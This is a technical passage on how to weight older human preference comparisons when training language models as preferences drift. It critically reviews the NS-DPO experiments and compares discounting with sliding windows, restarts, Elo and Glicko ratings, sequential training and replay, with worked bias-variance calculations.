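If every step has the same number of comparisons, all 100 steps together carry about as much weight as 20 steps at full weight. The newest 14 steps hold just over half of that total, and the weighted average age is about 18 steps. A model trained this way therefore reflects older preferences, even if the developer thinks it follows the latest ones.

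How well the discount handles an abrupt change depends on when the change comes. The table shows the share of total weight on comparisons made after a change point, with and without the discount.

| Preferences change at step | Share of new preferences, equal weights | Share of new preferences, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

With a discount factor of 0.95, older comparisons still carry slightly more than half the weight if only the last 13 steps reflect the new preferences. A developer would then need a smaller factor.

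### A small test with known preferences

Son and colleagues first tested the method on a small, fully controlled artificial problem. Each prompt was a list of four random numbers, there were 16 possible answers, and eight features described each combination of prompt and answer. An artificial judge chose between pairs of answers according to the weight it gave each feature. The researchers drew 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps, 2,000 in all.

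For the first 33 steps, the judge's preferences depended on only four of the eight features. They shifted gradually to the other four over the next 33 steps, and depended only on those four for the final 34. The researchers then measured how often each trained model picked the better answer in 100 new pairs, and averaged the results over ten runs.

NS-DPO scored above 80% for every discount factor tried between 0.5 and 0.97. Above 0.97, it began to behave like ordinary DPO, which did worst of the methods in the test. With small discount factors, NS-DPO needed more training steps to reach the same accuracy, because only the last few time steps contributed much to each update.

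The rival method was SW-DPO, in which a sliding window keeps only the comparisons of the last $w$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SW}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i:\; T-t_i \le w} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

SW-DPO eventually did about as well as NS-DPO with a window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period after the judge's values had settled. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy more slowly. Windows longer than 33 steps included comparisons from before the values settled, and accuracy fell. Even with the 33-step window, SW-DPO needed more training steps than NS-DPO. Son and colleagues attribute this to the older comparisons, which still contain some useful information and which NS-DPO keeps at a reduced weight.

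The wide range of workable discount factors is encouraging, but it was easy to achieve on this artificial problem. With $\gamma = 0.5$, about 97% of the weight falls on the last five steps, or 100 comparisons, which may be enough to learn how a judge values eight features but would be far too few for a chatbot that handles thousands of kinds of request. The judge's values had also stopped changing 34 steps before the end, so a method only had to weight that stable period heavily. If the values had still been changing at step 100, both NS-DPO and SW-DPO would have lagged behind them.

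### Tests on a language model

The larger experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. To save computing power, Son and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts a small set of added weights. They compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO and with IPO, a variant of DPO that also doesn't use the comparisons' dates.

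Their measure was reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which $h$ favours the answer that present preferences favour. Guessing gives 50%.

#### Opinions from different countries

One dataset came from GlobalOpinionQA, which records the share of people in each country who chose each answer to survey questions about world affairs. The researchers turned these shares into preferences between two answers. If 40% of a country's respondents chose one option and 10% chose another, the first was preferred to the second with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$, or 80%.

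They then simulated a population whose opinions changed over 100 steps. Its opinions were those of the United States for the first third of the steps, a mix of the United States' and another country's for the middle third, and the other country's for the last third. They did this with Germany, Japan and Brazil, and kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. Each of the three training sets had 10,000 comparisons, and the test used questions that were not in the training data.

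NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ stayed above 60% accuracy for all three countries, while the methods with equal weights scored around 55%, and the gap reached nearly ten percentage points. This is a clear improvement, but with accuracy only somewhat above 60%, the model still got many unseen questions wrong.

This experiment also tested tDPO, which writes the time step into the prompt and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. It did little better than DPO. In principle, the model could learn that one answer was popular at step 10 and another at step 90, without losing any data, and the developer could then prompt it for step 101.

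This version of tDPO may have failed because the model had to learn from scratch what the step numbers meant and never saw the number 101 during training. It also had to connect the date with changes of opinion across many different questions. A real calendar date might work better, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of dated text. The failure of this version with a small model is weak evidence against writing dates into prompts in general.

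#### A switch between two reward models

For the next experiment, the researchers took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and replaced the labels. They gave each of the 10,000 training comparisons a random date and set a change point at step 51, 66 or 81. They used one reward model, PairRM, to pick the better answer in comparisons dated before the change point, and another, ArmoRM, for those dated after it and for the 500 test pairs.

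The experiments also varied the strength of the change by adjusting the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. At 100%, the new reward model reversed the old one's preference on every pair.

When the share was high, DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and it did worse the later the change came. NS-DPO stayed above 50% in every setting. In this experiment and the next, it led DPO by as much as 20 points when the change was both strong and late. The weights explain much of this difference. When the change comes at step 81, there are four old comparisons for every new one, and ordinary DPO weights them all equally, whereas NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the new ones 65% of the weight.

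NS-DPO performed about as well as DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. If preferences change at step 51, the change affects only the older half of the data, so reversing 70% of verdicts makes 35% of all the labels out of date. DPO can often work despite that many wrong labels. Real preferences probably change much less than this. If a developer's users had reversed their views on only a tenth of pairs, these results would give little reason to expect a visible gain from discounting.

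#### From helpful to harmless

The third dataset used prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Some are requests a chatbot should probably refuse, such as how best to rob a shop. The researchers used ArmoRM's helpfulness score to label the older comparisons and its safety score to label the newer ones. The dataset had 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing.

When preferences changed suddenly, NS-DPO beat DPO and IPO by a margin that grew as the change point came closer to the present, whether the two scores disagreed on 70%, 80% or 90% of the pairs. When preferences changed gradually, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than ten points, although its accuracy depended on the discount factor. The printed formula for the gradual change has its two mixing weights the wrong way round. As written, it would make preferences jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness and jump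 to safety again at step 66. The researchers presumably ran the intended schedule and mistyped the formula.

#### No drift at all

Finally, Son and colleagues trained on a version of UltraFeedback in which ArmoRM had labelled every comparison, so preferences never changed. NS-DPO matched DPO. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know whether preferences have drifted can use NS-DPO without harm.

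One experiment is weak support for that advice. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the total weight of the 10,000 comparisons falls to about 2,000, with no visible effect on the results in this case. But with 500 test pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed. A developer with a few hundred comparisons on a rare subject might see a much larger decline.

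### How far the evidence goes

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift. No experiment used people who had judged the same answers at different dates. The country experiment replaced one population with another, and the other two replaced one automatic judge with another. A developer who found changes like these in their own data would usually need to weight by group or label the old pairs again. Son and colleagues also assumed that only the newest judge matters, which made age a perfect guide to whose verdict to trust. Their results show that the loss can follow a known change of labels, but not that people's preferences between chatbot answers change enough, or in a suitable pattern, for this to help.

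In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also used information that a developer wouldn't have. They calculated the discount factor from the change point $t_{\text{cp}}$ itself:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\text{cp}}}$$

A change at step 51 gives a discount factor of about 0.91, and a change at step 81 gives about 0.76. In both cases, a comparison from the moment of the change has less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest, so the formula almost removes everything from before the change. Part of NS-DPO's lead on this dataset must come from setting the discount factor using the time of the change, since DPO and IPO did not use this information. The UltraFeedback and country experiments are fairer because the researchers used 0.95 throughout.

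The language-model experiments lack the most natural baselines. The researchers tested SW-DPO only on the artificial problem, and they did not report training DPO on just the comparisons made after the change, an obvious choice for anyone who knew the change point. With 15,000 comparisons and a change at step 81, about 3,000 would remain. If DPO did as well on those 3,000 as NS-DPO did on all 15,000, the old comparisons would have contributed nothing.

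Reward accuracy also has weaknesses. It measures how often the model ranks the answer people now prefer above the other in an existing pair, but nobody judged the answers the trained models wrote. It can also be high when training has made both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell further.

Before any preference training, Son and colleagues trained Llama 2 to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, without discounting the old ones, and used the result as the reference model for every method. If most of the data was old, the reference model had already learned to write the kind of answer people used to prefer. Reward accuracy doesn't capture this problem, because $h$ measures only the change from the reference model.

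Suppose the reference model writes the outdated answer A four times as often as the newer favourite B. NS-DPO then trains the model towards B, and $h$ reaches 0.05 in B's favour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of B over A have risen by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The test counts this pair as correct, but the model still writes A about 2.4 times as often as B. A developer who uses NS-DPO should therefore also check the dates of the answers in the earlier imitation stage, and discount or replace the old ones.

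Recency weighting also cannot remove the delay between training and use. Son and colleagues train on stored data and then release a model that stays fixed, so its users in the following year get the preferences from when training ended.

### The published version and related methods

Son and colleagues rewrote the abstract for the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. The new abstract puts more emphasis on the theory, which gives an upper bound on the error when the exact form of the drift is unknown. It still describes experiments that use reward models to introduce drift into popular datasets, and it mentions no test on timestamped human choices.

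Two other methods from 2025 deal with related problems. Liao's method weights turns within a conversation by $e^{-(T-t)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the effective memory length in turns. This is the NS-DPO exponential rule with $\gamma = e^{-1/\tau}$, so a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 19.5. The analysis separates error caused by outdated evidence from error caused by too little evidence. But because the method discounts turns and not stored comparisons, its results provide little evidence about NS-DPO.

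*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem, that static datasets misrepresent users whose preferences differ between regions and change with culture. Distributionally robust training prepares a model for the worst case among all the patterns of preference within some distance of the training data. It needs no dates, which is useful when nobody recorded them, but without dates it can't account for which way preferences have moved. In the example of the 1,000 comparisons, it would guard against the true support for A being somewhat above or below 74%, but the dates are needed to see that support had fallen to 20%.

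A convincing replication of NS-DPO would need preference comparisons with real dates. Researchers could set aside the newest month for testing and choose the discount factor using only earlier months. The baselines should include ordinary DPO, DPO trained only on recent comparisons, and NS-DPO with the dates randomly shuffled. If shuffled dates worked as well as real ones, the benefit would not come from tracking changes in preferences.

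### When long training wears the discount away

Even a well-chosen discount may lose its effect during training. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weighting examples affected what deep networks learned early in training. The effect shrank as training continued, provided the network could classify all its training examples correctly.

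When examples don't conflict, discounting the older ones doesn't change the result that training approaches. For example, a large enough model can learn both an old and a new comparison if they involve unrelated prompts. Whatever the old comparison's weight, its loss falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain of the recorded choice. Son and colleagues note a related problem in their proofs. If all the recorded choices between two answers favour the same one, the DPO loss keeps pushing the difference between the answers' implicit scores towards infinity.

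A simplified calculation shows the discount fading. Assume the model learns each comparison separately, starting from $h = 0$, and that $h$ grows at a rate of $w\,\sigma(-h)$, where $w$ is the recency weight. After a training time $s$,

$$e^{h} + h = 1 + ws$$

The weight appears only as a multiplier of the training time, so a comparison with a weight of 0.077 reaches the same end point as a new one but takes 13 times as long.

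| Stage of training | Probability given to a new recorded choice | Probability given to one 50 steps old |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | 53% |
| Late | 99.8% | 97% |

Early in training, the model has learned the newer choice and almost nothing from the older one, but by the late stage it has learned both. If the older choice reflects a preference people no longer hold, the model now reproduces that preference with near certainty and may apply it to similar prompts.

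This can't happen when comparisons contradict each other directly. In the 1,000-comparison example, everybody judged the same two answers and some disagreed, so no model can fit every comparison. With old comparisons weighted at 0.05, the best-fitting share for A is 39% however long training lasts. The artificial test of NS-DPO is similar, because a model with eight parameters can't memorise 2,000 comparisons from a judge whose values changed.

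The danger is greatest when all the parameters of a large model are trained, with many passes over the data and only one comparison per prompt. It is smaller with a single pass, or with many conflicting judgements of the same answers. LoRA may also help, since it trains fewer parameters and so leaves less capacity to memorise individual comparisons. This may be one reason the discount worked in the Llama 2 experiments, so those results don't show whether it would also work with full training of a larger model.

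Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, did too, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. They considered the L2 penalty an awkward remedy because a developer would have to adjust it to get the intended weighting. Son and colleagues include an L2 penalty in the version of the loss they analyse mathematically, but the NS-DPO loss derived above doesn't have one.

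*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022), a later reply by Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. The logistic loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as the model grows more certain. Wang and colleagues showed that weights keep their effect with losses that shrink more slowly. DPO uses the logistic loss, so the warning applies to it, although both groups studied classifiers, not language models trained on preferences.

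A developer can check for the problem by finding old comparisons that people have since reversed and tracking how often the model agrees with the old verdicts. If agreement falls and then climbs, the discount is losing its effect, and training should stop earlier. Deleting the old comparisons avoids the problem, because a comparison with a weight of zero in the formula above leaves $h$ at zero however long training lasts. A sliding window could therefore do better than a discount in long training runs, even though it learned more slowly in the artificial test.

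## Windows, restarts, rating updates and training in date order

A developer can favour recent feedback without giving each comparison a discounted weight. A sliding window deletes comparisons once they reach a certain age, and a restart deletes them when a test detects that preferences have changed. Rating systems such as Elo update scores after every new choice. Many developers also favour recent feedback without meaning to, because they train on each batch as it arrives.

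### Sliding windows

At each time step, the developer adds the newest comparisons, deletes those older than $w$ steps and trains on the rest at equal weight. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues instead kept the last 3,000 comparisons, regardless of age. When feedback arrives unevenly, the two methods keep different data, since 3,000 comparisons may cover a week in a busy period and a year in a quiet one.

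A fair test of a window against a discount should give them the same effective sample size. If every step brings equally many comparisons and the record is long, the effective sample size of a discount, measured in steps of data, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_a \gamma^{a}\right)^2}{\sum_a \gamma^{2a}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $a$ is the age in steps. For $\gamma = 0.95$ this is 39 steps, so the matching window is 39 steps long. The average age of the data is then also the same, 19 steps.

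Suppose support for answer A has long been 80% and drops overnight to 20%. The table shows the share that a Bradley–Terry fit would give to A afterwards.

| Steps since the change | 39-step window | Discount, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 56% |
| 20 | 49% | 42% |
| 30 | 34% | 33% |
| 39 | 20% | 28% |
| 60 | 20% | 23% |

The discount reacts sooner than the window because it gives the newest comparisons the most weight from the start. Its fitted share for A falls below half after 14 steps, compared with 20 for the window. But after 39 steps the window contains no old preferences, while the discount's fitted share is still off by eight points.

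When the change is gradual, the window and the discount give almost equal estimates. If support for A falls by one percentage point a step for 60 steps, from 80% to 20%, the window gives 39% at the end of the decline and the discount gives 38%. Both are about 19 points too high, because during a steady trend the error depends only on the average age of the data. After the decline stops, the window takes another 38 steps to reach 20%, when the discount is still almost three points too high.

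Rare prompts are a reason to prefer the discount to the window. If people compared answers to an unusual tax question only once, 45 steps ago, the window excludes that comparison. The discount keeps it at a tenth of its original weight, which may be enough to guide the model when no newer comparison contradicts it.

### Restarting after a change

A window goes on deleting data even when preferences are stable. A restart avoids this by waiting for evidence of a change point:

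1. Train on all comparisons since the last restart, at equal weight.
2. When a new batch arrives, check how well the trained model predicts its choices.
3. If the predictions are worse than chance variation would explain, delete everything before the new batch and start again from there.

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people will choose A over B, each batch has 20 comparisons of the two, and the developer restarts if 10 or fewer favour A. If support is still 80%, a needless restart occurs about once in 400 batches. If support has dropped to 20%, the first batch after the change almost certainly triggers a restart. If it has dropped only to 70%, a restart takes 21 batches on average. Cumulative tests, which add up small departures from the prediction over many batches, detect such small drops sooner.

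Slow drift causes a further problem because the model keeps training on the batches that arrive during the drift. Its predicted support for A falls along with people's actual support, so each new batch looks less surprising than it should.

A restart triggered by a false alarm deletes every valid comparison. Even after a correct alarm, a restart leaves only 20 choices to learn from, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. New annotators or new instructions can also set off the alarm, so a developer should rule these out before deleting anything.

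### Elo as a gradient step

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, doesn't need to store old games. It keeps one rating for each player and adjusts two ratings after every game. With preference data, the players can be answers or the models that write them. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the players' ratings, the update is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \eta\,(o-p), \qquad R_j \leftarrow R_j - \eta\,(o-p), \qquad p = \sigma(R_i - R_j)$$

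Here $o$ is 1 if player $i$ wins and 0 if $i$ loses, $p$ is the predicted chance that $i$ wins, and $\eta$ is the step size. The ratings change much more after an upset than after an expected win.

This rule follows from the Bradley–Terry model. The log-likelihood of a single game, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, is

$$\ell = o \log \sigma(z) + (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = R_i - R_j$$

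The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$. Therefore

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz} = o(1-p) - (1-o)p = o - p$$

Raising $R_i$ widens the gap $z$ and raising $R_j$ narrows it, so the gradient is $o-p$ for player $i$ and $-(o-p)$ for player $j$. A step of size $\eta$ along this gradient is exactly the Elo update. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the match is exact only for the logistic function. Elo's original version used the normal curve, so the match there is approximate.

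An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses the same gradient as Elo, which takes one step per game and doesn't revisit earlier games. The Bradley–Terry fit assumes constant skills and repeats the steps over all the games until the ratings settle, as *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains.

#### Why a constant step forgets

Consider a player who always meets the same opponent, whose rating stays fixed at 0. If the player's own rating $R$ is also close to 0, then $\sigma(R) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{R}{4}$, and the update becomes

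$$R \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{4}\right) R + \eta\left(o - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a step of 0.2, this is $0.95R + 0.2(o - \tfrac{1}{2})$. A win adds 0.1 to the rating, a loss subtracts 0.1, and each later game multiplies the effect of all earlier ones by 0.95. After 14 more games, a win contributes 0.049. These are the same weights as in NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$, except that age is measured in games.

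Older games lose weight because the step is constant. If the step shrank as $4/t$, where $t$ is the number of games so far, the same equation would weight every game equally.

Chess organisations write the step on a larger scale, where 0.2 corresponds to about 35 points. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the usual range as 10 to 40 points, or 0.06 to 0.23 on the smaller scale. Against an equal, fixed opponent, a result loses half its influence after about 48 games with a 10-point step and 12 with a 40-point step. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that the step is a learning rate, so one can choose it by testing predictions on held-out games.

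Larger steps also make ratings noisier. In a simulation with 30 players, Szczecinski found that ratings varied around their long-run averages by about 42 points when the step averaged 20, and by about 76 when it was 60.

An Elo step is harder to interpret than a discount based on dates. Twenty games may take an afternoon or a year, so the ratings of popular answers lose old evidence sooner. The discount also depends on how close the contest is, because the general factor is $1-\eta p(1-p)$. With the same step of 0.2, a player who wins 90% of the time has a factor of 0.982, and a result takes 38 games to lose half its influence. If the opponent's rating moves as well, an equal contest multiplies the old gap between the two players by 0.9 per game instead of 0.95.

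#### Testing whether order matters

A developer can check whether order affects ratings by computing them with the games in their true order and again after shuffling. Tang and colleagues did this with 11.6 million online chess games from 2014. The ratings from the true order were a clear outlier compared with those from 100 random orders.

That result alone doesn't show that players' skills changed. Websites tend to match players of similar strength, so players' opponents also change as their ratings change. A preference dataset has the same problem if the prompts or the models being compared change over time.

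### Glicko and other models of moving scores

Elo makes the same adjustment whether a rating is based on three games or three thousand. Glicko, a system by the statistician Mark Glickman, also stores a rating deviation for each player, which measures how uncertain the rating is. If a newcomer with a deviation of 350 beats an equally rated opponent whose rating is certain, the newcomer gains 175 points. A player with a deviation of 50 gains only 7 points from the same win.

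Each game reduces the deviation and time away from the game increases it. After $t$ rating periods without play, the deviation grows from $D$ to

$$\min\left(\sqrt{D^2 + c^2t},\; 350\right)$$

where $c$ sets how quickly old evidence becomes unreliable. If $c^2 = 1{,}200$, a deviation of 50 grows to about 120 in ten periods, and the next win over an equal opponent is worth 37 points instead of 7. Applied to preference data, this would make a verdict that nobody had checked for a year easier to overturn, while leaving the verdict itself in place until new choices arrived.

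Glicko needs the growth term to follow change. Tang and colleagues tested a version without it, in which deviations only shrink and old results never fade. They also tested Elo with a step size that shrank over time. On 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, the average prediction loss was 0.6602 for Glicko and 0.6607 for Elo, against 0.693 for guessing. We can learn little from these figures about whether forgetting helps, because both systems were moving towards weighting all votes equally.

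A dynamic Bradley–Terry model makes the movement of scores explicit. It assumes that a score changes by a random amount with variance $q$ between games, and then updates it according to how uncertain it has become. With an equal, fixed opponent and regular games, the step settles at the value for which

$$\frac{1}{\eta} = \frac{1}{\eta + q} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The left side is the precision after a game. The right side contains the precision just before the game, which allows for drift in the score since the previous one, and the information from the game. A step of 0.2 gives $q \approx 0.0105$, so it suits a player whose true score typically moves by about 0.10, or 18 chess points, between games. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) likewise interprets Elo's step as the speed at which skills change. A developer who picks a step is therefore also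 assuming how fast preferences change.

These models work well for a few hundred chess players or chatbots, but a language model can write an almost unlimited number of answers, too many to keep a separate rating and deviation for each. NS-DPO avoids the problem by fitting only the present scores, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain those scores are.

### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using sequential Elo

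Chatbot Arena ranked models with Elo from its launch in May 2023. That December, LMSYS replaced Elo's sequential updates with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes so far, more than 130,000. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the change, gives two reasons. LMSYS had every vote in one place, so it didn't need a method that works one vote at a time. Most of the models were also static, so their performance should not depend on when people judged them.

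Elo's sensitivity to recent games had been a nuisance. LMSYS tried to find an update step small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for new models to rise quickly, but the ratings still varied considerably. While still using Elo, it then shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the resulting ratings. This made the ratings stable but removed the extra weight on recent votes. The Bradley–Terry fit that replaced Elo produced similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, with confidence intervals that better reflected how many votes each model had. A later Arena post still uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of models.

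Some commercial models change without notice. OpenAI's GPT-4 API switched from the March version to the June version on 27 June, and LMSYS had been counting votes for both as votes for one model. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies a 57% chance that the March version would win a direct contest. Splitting the record this way works like a restart with a known change point, except that it keeps the old votes under the old name.

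The gap might also have arisen because visitors changed after June, or because the March version had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS therefore put the March version back on the site and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well.

LMSYS's argument for equal weights doesn't apply directly to preference optimisation, because it concerns whether the models changed, and a developer needs to know whether the people judging them changed.

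### Training in date order

Developers often update a language model by training its current parameters on the latest batch of comparisons. This favours that batch for the same reason that Elo favours recent games. DPO's error factor $\sigma(-h)$ corresponds to Elo's $1-p$ after a win. While the model trains on new comparisons, the loss has no term to correct errors on old ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, suppose the model first trains on the 900 old ones until it gives A an 80% chance of winning, then trains only on the 100 new ones, of which 20% favour A. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that training changes only the score gap between A and B, with a step of 0.05 per comparison.

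| Passes through the new batch | A's fitted share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 20% |

One pass has about the same effect as giving each old comparison a weight of 0.05. That weight follows from the step size and the number of passes, which developers usually set for other reasons. If the model trained on all 1,000 comparisons in random order for long enough, it would end up near the pooled figure of 74%.

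Training in date order favours recent comparisons less if the learning rate falls towards zero during a single run. The newest comparisons come last and get the smallest updates, so the run may even favour older ones. Raising the learning rate again for each new batch of data restores the advantage of recent comparisons.

In *From Personal to Collective*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained in date order. They divided many users' histories into periods and trained a small add-on to a Llama model on each period in turn, starting each time from the previous result. They argue that this reduces the influence of outdated patterns without a hand-set decay schedule. On a news-classification task, accuracy rose from 80.7% with one period to 84.2% with five and 85.9% with ten. On a product-rating prediction task, ten periods did slightly worse than five.

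These gains might come partly from splitting training into stages. Training on the same periods in shuffled order would show how much of the improvement depends on date order.

#### Replaying old comparisons

Replay mixes a sample of old comparisons into each new batch, so training continues to correct errors on both, and more passes no longer erase the effect of the old data. The developer controls the balance by choosing the proportion of old comparisons in the mix. In the example, A's fitted share settles at 50% if old comparisons make up half of the training mix, and at 26% if they make up a tenth.

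Replay is most useful for prompts that the new batch doesn't cover, where the old comparisons are the only evidence. It does harm when it trains the model on judgements that people have since reversed. A developer can reduce this harm by leaving out old comparisons that conflict with new ones on the same or similar prompts.

Earlier researchers in continual preference learning, which trains a model on one set of preferences after another, mostly treated forgetting as a fault. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 aim to limit it. CPPO, a version of the reinforcement-learning stage, weights training examples according to whether they should teach the model something new or reinforce what it already does. COPR penalises the model for moving away from the best behaviour under earlier preferences. Both suit a developer who wants to add a new subject and keep the old ones. But if people have changed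 their minds about a subject, protecting their earlier preferences works against the update.

#### People who give no new feedback

Sequential updates can also harm people who haven't given any recent feedback. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Amazon reviews of beauty products and toys. A language model had to pick a user's next product from 30 candidates. Only about 5% of users were active, meaning they had new reviews after the first update date, so the results for all users mostly reflect the inactive ones.

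| Update method | Beauty, active users | Beauty, all users | Toys, active users | Toys, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 42.7% | 36.1% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Training on new data only | 44.1% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Retraining on all data | 43.8% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| EvoRec | 46.0% | 37.8% | 38.7% | 33.6% |

For beauty products, training on new data alone helped active users but made results slightly worse overall. For toys, it lowered accuracy both for active users and overall. Retraining on all the data improved both results on both datasets, but it takes far more computing time with a large model. The damage from training on new data alone grew when the researchers repeated the update three times.

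EvoRec, the researchers' own method, changes only the layers that respond most strongly to the new data. During the update it also uses a form of replay, running inactive users' old histories through the model and penalising changes from the earlier model's predictions. Too large a penalty kept the model from adapting to active users, while too small a one made results worse overall.

The method also deletes a few old purchases that a smaller model flags as irrelevant to an active user's current taste. Without this filter, accuracy for active users fell from 46.0% to 45.1% on beauty products. Filtering depends on how well the smaller model identifies irrelevant purchases. With a simpler model, deleting purchases brought no gain on beauty products.

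The study tests each inactive user on the last product they reviewed before the update, so a model scores better if it retains their old tastes. This doesn't establish that those tastes stayed the same, since some users may have changed their preferences and shopped elsewhere. The same uncertainty affects chatbot feedback. Training on the newest batch gives more influence to people who rated answers recently, and someone who stopped rating may be content, have changed their mind, or have left.

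## The trade-off between stale data and too little data

Every way of favouring recent feedback gives up some data. A developer who keeps a long record trains partly on preferences people no longer hold, while one who keeps only the last few comparisons leaves too much to chance. Statisticians call the error from outdated data bias and the error from chance variance. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer answer A today and $\hat p$ is the developer's estimate of it, the average squared error is the sum of the two parts:

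$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$$

A smaller discount factor lowers the first term and raises the second.

### How much data a discount leaves

Suppose people compare the same two answers many times. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives A its weighted share of the choices, $\hat p = \sum_i w_i o_i / \sum_i w_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if person $i$ chose A and 0 otherwise. If the choices are independent and each has variance $v$, then

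$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = v\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

With $n$ equally weighted choices the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Now let the weights be $\gamma^a$ for age $a$, with $m$ comparisons at every step and a long record. The weights for one comparison per step add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and their squares to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, so

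$$n_{\text{eff}} = m\,\frac{1-\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2} = m\,\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{mean age} = \frac{\sum_a a\gamma^a}{\sum_a \gamma^a} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, this gives 39 steps of data with a mean age of 19 steps, the same figures used earlier to match a window to a discount. The total weight, 20 steps, understates how much information remains. In the experiment where preferences never changed, for example, discounting cut the total weight of 10,000 comparisons to about 2,000, but the effective sample size was still about 3,900. Discounting would therefore make standard errors about 1.6 times as large as with equal weights.

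### A steady drift

Suppose support for A rises from 40% to 60% over 100 steps, by 0.2 percentage points a step, and 20 people compare A with B at each step. The developer wants to know the support at the newest step.

The bias is 0.002 times the mean age of the data. Near 50%, the variance of one choice is about 0.25, so the random error, or standard error, is $0.5/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. The typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared random error. The last column shows the same calculation with only two comparisons a step.

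| γ | Mean age in steps | Bias | Random error, 20 a step | Typical error, 20 a step | Typical error, 2 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.204 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.118 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 41 | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 49.5 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

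With 20 comparisons a step, the best discount factor is about 0.90. It gives a typical error of three percentage points, less than a third of the error with equal weights. Factors from 0.85 to 0.93 do almost as well. With two comparisons a step, the best factor rises to about 0.95. Giving older comparisons more weight helps when data are scarce, because chance causes more error than it does with 20 comparisons, while drift causes the same amount.

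To find the best value directly, write $u$ for the mean age and $c$ for the drift per step. The effective sample size is then $m(2u+1)$, and the squared error is

$$c^2u^2 + \frac{1}{4m(2u+1)}$$

This is smallest when

$$u(2u+1)^2 = \frac{1}{4mc^2}$$

With 20 comparisons per step, the right-hand side is 3,125, so $u \approx 8.9$ and $\gamma \approx 0.90$. With two per step, it is 31,250, so $u \approx 19.5$ and $\gamma \approx 0.95$. When the memory is long, $u$ is roughly proportional to the cube root of $1/m$, so with a tenth of the data, the memory should be a little over twice as long.

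Collecting more data also helps less when preferences change. With fixed preferences, ten times as many comparisons would normally cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Here they cut it from 0.068 to 0.031, a factor of 2.2, because the developer uses part of the extra data to shorten the memory.

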